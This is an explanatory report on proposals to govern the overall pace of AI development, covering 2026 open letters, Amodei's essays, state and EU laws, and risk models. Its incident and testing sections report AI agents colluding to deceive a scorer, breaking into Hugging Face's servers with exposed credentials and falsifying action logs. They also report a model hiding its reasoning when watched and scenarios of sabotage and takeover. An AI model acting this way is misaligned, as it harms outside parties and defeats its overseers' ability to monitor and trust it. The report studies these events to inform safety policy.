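# Governing the overall pace of AI development rather than particular systems

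## What does it mean to govern the pace of AI, and who has proposed it?

Pace governance is AI policy that targets how fast AI capabilities advance across a company, a country or the world. The more common approach is system-level governance, in which authorities test, license, restrict or audit a particular model or use. Pace governance became central to AI politics in 2026. In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the United States government to help develop ways to slow the field. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an actual slowdown, and President Trump rejected the proposal within days.

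### How AI capabilities grow

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a developer feeds the model data and practice tasks while an algorithm adjusts those numbers to improve the output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training, inference and experiments with new methods all use compute, meaning computing power. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. It includes unreleased models, because developers can use a new model for their own research before the public sees it.

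Capabilities grow partly because companies buy more chips. They also grow through algorithmic progress: improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

A company that doubles its chips while its methods become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. If a government froze the number of chips, the methods could still become more efficient.

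AI itself now contributes to both. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems taking over meaningful parts of the work of designing and training their successors. At one end of what the term covers, a model writes code for human researchers, which is already routine. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code going into its codebase. At the other end is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. The worry is that if better models find methods that yield still better models, the rate of progress can itself keep rising.

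### Rules for uses, models and companies

A law can target a use of AI, a model, the company that develops it, or the rate of progress. The European Union's AI Act has rules for uses. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as machines, whether they run on a small, old model or a frontier model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that companies that ignore the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027.

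The same Act puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can underlie many different products. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a powerful jet engine, which may be risky before anyone knows what it will drive. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must address dangers such as loss of control and the use of models to develop biological weapons. The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Crossing this threshold triggers the duties but does not cap compute, so a company that meets them may go on to train a model with a hundred times as much.

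The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the most advanced developers received questions about safety and security, and more than 30 companies received questions about training data and copyright.

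American states have gone further towards regulating AI companies themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

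Lawyers call this approach entity-based regulation when the law covers a company because of its own features, such as its revenue or research budget. California's test is a hybrid, since it also counts the compute used to develop a single model. Looking at the company is attractive because algorithmic progress gradually weakens any compute threshold. Next year's developer may reach the same capability with fewer operations and fall below the threshold. A company's size is harder to reduce, and duties on the company can cover its internal research as well as its products.

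None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. A regulator's order might delay one model, and audits take time, but a developer that meets every duty can still advance as quickly as its chips, staff and AI systems allow. A pace rule would limit that speed directly, for instance by making a company wait between generations of models.

### Pacing, pausing and banning

On a graph of the best model's capability over time, pacing makes the line less steep, and a pause makes it flat for a while. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work, caps the line without changing its slope below the cap. Politicians often want more than one of these at once, but each has to be enforced differently. A government enforcing a ban has to define the forbidden system precisely. A government enforcing a pause has to say which activities must stop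 and what would let them resume. Pacing allows research to continue, so someone has to judge what rate of progress is too fast.

The speed of AI development is also separate from its direction. Two countries could advance AI capabilities equally fast while one focuses on AI that finds and repairs software flaws and the other on AI that exploits them. A government could pursue differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, without slowing anything down.

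### The open letters of 2023, 2025 and 2026

The first widely noticed call was for a pause, which did not happen. In an open letter published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if such a pause did not happen. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

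In October 2025 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, joined other signatories in calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter, which set a minimum number of months, the statement would keep the restriction in place until these conditions were met. It left developers free to keep improving AI that falls short of superintelligence.

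By early 2026 some heads of AI companies said they were willing to slow down if others did too, though nobody had a way to verify that others had. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected two such remarks. In January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

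That gap is the subject of "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that employees of the AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They warn of "a real risk" that automated AI research will accelerate capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They note that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the frontier. They do not ask any company to slow down now, propose a speed limit, or say what would justify using the tools.

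This restraint helps to explain who signed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the count at 1,224 a day later and reprinted a tally by employer. Anthropic had 546 signatures, about 9.8% of its staff, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Musk's company xAI was missing. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn, and a signature campaign is a poor guide to what the 90-odd percent who didn't sign think. The seniority of the signers is better evidence that people who direct frontier research take the danger seriously.

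Some of the letter's critics thought it far too mild. Its opening sentence says that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called this a strange way to describe a dispute among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He said authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it in those terms. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", which a reader can take to mean today's security failures even if a signatory means human extinction. And he thought security measures would be futile once recursive self-improvement was seriously under way. thezvi agreed that the wording was soft but defended it as deliberately ambiguous, so that people who agree on preparing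 for a slowdown could sign despite disagreeing about nearly everything else. Both can be right, since the letter shows broad support for being able to slow AI development but very little about when the signatories would want to do so.

Others doubted the signatories' motives. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web quotes him alongside critics who see established firms trying to keep out newer competitors. Sinofsky's remark applies better to a chief executive than to the hundreds of ordinary employees who signed. It also does not address the letter's reason for appealing to a government, which is that a company slowing down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled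 with doom".

### Amodei's essays

In an earlier essay, Amodei called even substantially slowing AI untenable, arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, while AI moves very quickly. One remedy is to make institutions faster. On 12 September he proposed slowing AI as well.

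Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building AI. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

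Amodei saw no value in the pause proposed in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). By his argument, a slowdown in which companies merely waited would gain little.

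His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
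3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

He insists throughout that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. On 30 November he repeated the point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three would extend the kind of regulation that Europe and the American states already have. The speed limits and the requirement to meet safety thresholds before advancing further would make it a pace law. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks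 to improve security and alignment.

Reactions to the November essay focused on whether Anthropic meant it. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but pointed to the company's lobbying. According to Common Dreams (2026), he said Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objected instead that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically beyond today's pace. A six-week delay addresses neither objection, but it shows that a leading company can slow a step of its work without waiting for a law.

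### Supporters and opponents

Amodei's main competitors backed him within days of the first essay. According to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in substance on "the need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms, while Musk posted that Amodei was "right". Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also signalled agreement. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is concrete, but agreeing that the frontier needs pacing does not commit a company to any particular speed.

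Senator Bernie Sanders called this "a start, but it's not enough", NDTV (2026) reported, and urged Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause AI. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill's supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a full pause on self-improving AI.

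A ban's scope depends heavily on its definition, and this bill's definition narrowed before its launch. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition at launch, given in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Under the early wording, a prosecutor could have argued that models already on sale were illegal. The later wording makes that argument harder, although both versions also forbid any system capable of disempowering humanity.

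Trump opposes any slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, and he called the warnings "a hoax" in a call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who also regards the risks as overblown. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports the other arguments on that side. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", in which established firms obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. These suspicions conflict, since the same rules can hardly both ruin the leading companies and entrench them. Sacks made a better argument when he said that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, and that it faces large liability claims if it does not.

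Trump also maintains that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. His administration used some of that power in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for several weeks over fears that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The Straits Times notes that officials had to rely on export-control law because no federal statute on AI safety exists. The suspension was drastic, but it governed particular systems rather than the overall pace of AI development, since it put no limit on developing the next models.

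On 29 September both camps signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include Trump, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies promise four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. All four concern how carefully a company develops its models rather than how fast. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". The accord states that it may one day make sense to turn these commitments into law. While Trump is president, a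 law governing the pace of AI development would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress.

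## Why might checking each system not be enough?

Supporters of pace governance think the overall danger could grow even if every frontier model passed a thorough safety test before release. Safety work may fall behind, companies may use risky models before releasing them, and some dangers may not show up in any test of a single model.

### Safety work has its own speed

The gap argument has two premises. The first is that AI capabilities can advance faster and faster, particularly when AI helps to build AI. The second is that safety work cannot speed up to match, because researchers need time to find out why a model misbehaves and legislators need time to agree on a response. If both are true, each model can pass the best test available while people understand less and less of what the models can do. Amodei uses this argument when he asks for a pace at which "risk prevention has time to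 keep up".

Audits could fall behind if a company produces models faster than auditors can check them. Suppose one team audits every new model from a company, and each audit takes two months. If a new model arrives every three months, the team finishes each audit with a month to spare. If AI-assisted research then cuts the interval to a month and a half, the company produces eight models a year but the team can audit only six, so each model waits half a month longer than the one before it.

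| Model | Training ends (month) | Audit begins (month) | Audit ends (month) | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 18 | 20 | 4 |
| 13 | 18 | 24 | 26 | 5 |

Suppose a company builds models faster than one team can audit them. Even if every audit is flawless, the result for the thirteenth model might arrive when the company already has five newer ones. A second team would clear the backlog, but each audit would take just as long, so its result would still arrive after the next model. Each team would also often start an audit before the other had learned anything it could pass on. The argument that safety work falls behind development is therefore strongest where that work takes time that extra staff cannot shorten.

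The second premise may be wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, so safeguards will improve along with capabilities. If AI also shortened the audits in the example to one month, the queue would disappear.

People may also fall behind in using AI safely. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard it. The operators of power grids and water systems could address this by adopting AI more slowly, without any change in the pace of AI development.

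### Models at work before release

A test before release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, where a new model may already be helping to design its successor. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, identify three premises behind the employees' letter of July 2026: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good way to address that danger. A release test would not help much against this danger, because a company could automate its research without releasing anything.

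*How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published a week after the letter, describes one such danger. A sufficiently capable model could sabotage AI research or train the next model to serve its own aims. The group suggests allowing AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The public would then probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it to build a better one. This would give society time to notice problems, which a release test alone does not ensure.

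Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) defends checks at release with an analogy to medicine. Laboratories develop dangerous compounds all the time, and regulators protect the public by requiring safety tests before a drug reaches pharmacies, while research can go on at full speed. The analogy works for harms that begin when a product reaches customers. But unlike an experimental drug, an AI system can help to invent the next one, and it can leave the laboratory by itself, as AI agents did in July 2026.

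### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model the company did not intend to release. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and did not intend the agents to communicate. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way.

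On 8 July, a stuck agent asked for help in the folder names of an internal software store that other agents could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had found a way to calculate the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their method as well, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

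One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. They took control of servers and obtained some private data. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

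Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the group. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the activity was out of bounds. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, and as far as the investigators could tell, all of these falsifications were small tests.

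The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well the company's safeguards worked. They also had to rely heavily on AI to read the evidence, because people could not have read it all in the time. The AI made errors that the investigators missed for a while. Its speed is encouraging for OpenAI's hope of faster safety work, but slow human checking is still needed to catch such errors.

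Better rules for internal testing would have addressed the incident more directly than a pace rule. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. One internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not grasp its significance. A regulator could require monitoring, isolation and prompt reporting for internal tests without limiting the pace of development.

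A waiting period would not have stopped these agents unless it also restricted testing, because they were taking a test, not designing a successor. A general slowdown would have delayed the arrival of agents this capable, and OpenAI might have used the extra time to extend its monitoring. But neither OpenAI's account nor the independent investigation shows that haste was why it had not already done so.

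Proponents cite the incident mainly because of what a more capable group of agents might do. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The aftermath also supports the idea that safety work takes time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held its largest planned run for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner saw this as a guide to what pacing should mean, with developers taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than observing a fixed delay. METR, which has proposed independent investigations of such incidents and their origins in training, acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or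 months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Groups of systems and sudden jumps

The incident is good evidence that many AI agents together can do harm that a test of one agent would miss. But about 95% of these agents ran on the same research model and the rest ran on another OpenAI model, so one company could have tested them as a group. The problem is harder when agents from different developers meet on the open internet, because no developer can test its rivals' unreleased models. A pace limit would help if it applied to all the leading developers, but it would not limit how many copies of today's models people run.

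Tests can also fail to predict a jump in ability. Evaluators have to guess which abilities to look for, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

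Slower progress would not necessarily make jumps easier to foresee, because if a rule only spaced new models further apart, each one might differ more from the last. The argument for slowing down is stronger when developers take small steps and test after each one, which is close to what OpenAI did in August when it ran smaller training experiments before its largest run.

### Targeting danger instead of speed

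If-then commitments are promises to add specified safeguards once tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets such a threshold for cyberattacks. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level, and then required monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei favours similar checkpoints, where a model would need evidence of specific safety properties to advance.

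An if-then commitment is attractive because it restricts a company only when danger appears. A speed limit would also delay harmless improvements, which Fist and Khan warn could include cures for diseases. But an if-then commitment needs a test that detects the danger and safeguards that are ready when it does. If capabilities advance fast enough, a company may build a dangerous system before anyone has worked out the safeguards.

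Companies can also weaken or withdraw voluntary commitments. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law could hold both companies to their promises, but it could not provide tests or safeguards that don't exist.

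Some of the strongest supporters of slowing AI concede that pace is the wrong thing to measure in principle. AI Futures Project calls it an "imperfect proxy" for the real goals of avoiding existential risk and reaching a good future. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should really stop using that model. The group also points out that if companies could spend only a fixed share of their compute on research, most of the time gained would come early, but extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more useful safety research.

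Limiting risk directly, rather than compute, would require someone to estimate the risk. The group acknowledges that assessors may get it wrong, that companies will put pressure on them, and that a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it dislikes. An auditor can check a compute limit more objectively. By December 2026, the group had argued in a newer post, cited in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that pacing based on safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a system is safe enough, was not the right approach for now. So even people who accept that compute is only a proxy for risk may prefer a crude limit that regulators can enforce.

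A deeper objection is that the speed of AI research matters less than pacing advocates assume. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations set the speed at which it changes society. For example, AI might make drug discovery much faster while clinical trials still take years. The useful question would then be how to make trials faster. They think that AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years ignore such obstacles, and that critics who rely mainly on slowing AI make the same mistake.

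They also doubt that success on easily checked tasks carries over to open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want many defences, centred on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider resilience the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself.

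Their argument is more convincing about benefits than about attacks. A hospital has to change how it works before patients benefit from a new drug, but Hugging Face did not have to adopt anything for OpenAI's agents to break in. The same attack supports their case for resilience, because the agents relied on exposed credentials and unknown software flaws. Fixing such weaknesses would also protect people against models from a country that refused to slow down.

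### Extending the rules to training and internal use

Some proposals would extend checks on individual systems to those that companies are training or using internally. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers to report risks from internal use and would create an emergency shutdown power, but would not require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. Amodei's outline, as Lifland quotes it, goes further. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step.

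Rules this broad would answer most of the internal-use argument. They would also cover groups of agents within one company, if evaluators tested them together, but not interactions between different companies' models. Sudden jumps would remain a worry to the extent that models can recognise tests. A pace rule would have the same problem unless companies used the extra time to develop better tests.

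The gap argument holds if companies can proceed while an assessment is still under way. If they had to wait for the result, the company in the example above could move forward with only six models a year instead of eight. The audit rule would then limit the pace of development to the speed at which audits could be completed.

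## Would slower progress lower the total risk, and what would it cost?

Slowing AI development lengthens the dangerous period, so it lowers the total risk only if it makes each year safer by enough to offset the extra years.

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of a catastrophe per year at time t, provided that none has happened yet. Over a period of T years:

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

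The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. The exponential term is the chance of getting through safely, and one minus that term is the cumulative risk. When the hazard is small, the cumulative risk is close to the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years.

### Risk from staying and risk from moving

A slowdown can do harm or good. To illustrate the harm with invented numbers, suppose powerful AI is widespread, defences against its misuse are weak, and the world faces a constant risk of 0.5% a year until the defences improve. If this stage lasts ten years, the cumulative risk is 4.9%. If a slowdown doubles the stage to twenty years, the risk rises to 9.5%.

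Now suppose that the danger comes from haste, because companies build new systems before they understand the old ones. Suppose also that the hazard rises with the square of the speed and is 2% a year at full speed. Crossing the stage at full speed takes ten years and carries a total risk of 18.1%. At half speed, the hazard is 0.5% a year and the crossing takes twenty years, so the total risk is 9.5%.

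Both examples have the same slow crossing, twenty years at 0.5%, and differ only in the fast crossing. People who had lived through a slowdown would not have seen the fast crossing, so they could not tell from experience alone whether slowing down had made them safer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction between state risk and transition risk, as Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. State risk lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and transition risk comes from the change to a new one. AI plausibly brings both. Criminals can misuse today's models every year until someone fixes the weaknesses they exploit, while the first model able to escape its developer's control poses a danger when it arrives.

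The hazard can be modelled as proportional to speed raised to some power ζ, where ζ = 0 gives the constant hazard above and ζ = 2 gives the hazard that comes from haste. If the time spent at each level of technology is proportional to 1/speed, the risk of crossing is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. Going faster is therefore safer when ζ is below 1, and going slower is safer when ζ is above 1. At exactly 1, speed makes no difference, as in Russian roulette with a fixed number of trigger pulls, where speed changes only the interval between them.

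### Can faster growth bring safety sooner?

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress usually lowers the total risk. They study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If the hazard never falls towards zero as technology advances, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. If it does fall towards zero, faster progress brings the safe period closer. Standing still would be the worst choice, because the world would face the same hazard for ever.

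In their second model, the hazard first rises and then falls, a shape that economists call a Kuznets curve. Each advance makes the world more dangerous, but society can give up some consumption to buy safety. Poor societies have more urgent uses for their money. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety.

In the worked example, faster progress modestly improves the odds of survival. With growth of 2% a year and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today, civilisation has roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

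Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk. With no policy response, the rule above applies, with the threshold at ζ = 1. If society responds optimally, the threshold can be much higher, and a brief acceleration can lower total risk even when the hazard rises with the square of speed. This is because faster progress prompts people to take more precautions, and in the model each precaution protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, but safety equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model overstates this advantage of speed.

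The argument for speed also assumes that policy is close to optimal and that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Both assumptions are harder to defend for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that slowing down can lower the risk if policy fails badly enough for long enough, and the United States still has no federal statute on AI safety. They also give a mathematical version of the gap argument, in which the second assumption fails because protective measures improve on their own schedule. Accelerating only the dangerous technology then turns a finite total hazard into an infinite one, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

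Society could also reduce the danger of each stage instead of rushing through it. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested spending more on safety at the same rate of growth, and doubted the case for speed if the risk peaks very high. Estimates of that peak differ enormously. In an illustration by AI Futures Project, going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Spread evenly, that is a hazard of about 0.9 a year, about 900 times the figure in the economists' example. The group supposes that good regulation might cut the total to around 40%, which is equivalent to capping the risk from each of three companies at roughly 1% a month.

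In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Slowing down to that rate reduces income but increases safety, while slowing down further reduces both. The result counts against stopping technology altogether, but it does not show whether AI is developing faster or slower than the safest rate.

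### Waiting to find out

Delay can also be useful because it gives people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector chooses when to switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's capability, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

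Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that none is coming. Suppose people initially put the chance that a disaster is coming at 20%, and that if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate falls to 8.4%, and after twenty to 3.3%. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology first where it could do the least damage, and to spread it faster as confidence grows. Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

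A surprising result is that faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. Its potential damage grows faster, and waiting forfeits a smaller share of its value. If people discount the future at 5% a year and the technology improves by 2% a year, waiting one year to use it forfeits about 3% of its total discounted value. If it improves by 4.5% a year, the loss is about 0.5%, because most of the value lies further in the future.

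Delay sacrifices little in the model only if the technology keeps improving while nobody uses it. The model therefore supports deploying AI slowly more strongly than developing it slowly, and a pace rule would slow development. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors adopt the technology. If they could discover the danger only through use, waiting would teach them less. The case for delay is strongest when mistakes are hard to undo and evidence arrives before widespread use.

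### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when a society should stop using a technology that brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% historically in the United States, but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. By standard estimates, a year of life in America is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Jones shows that society should keep using AI as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten here.

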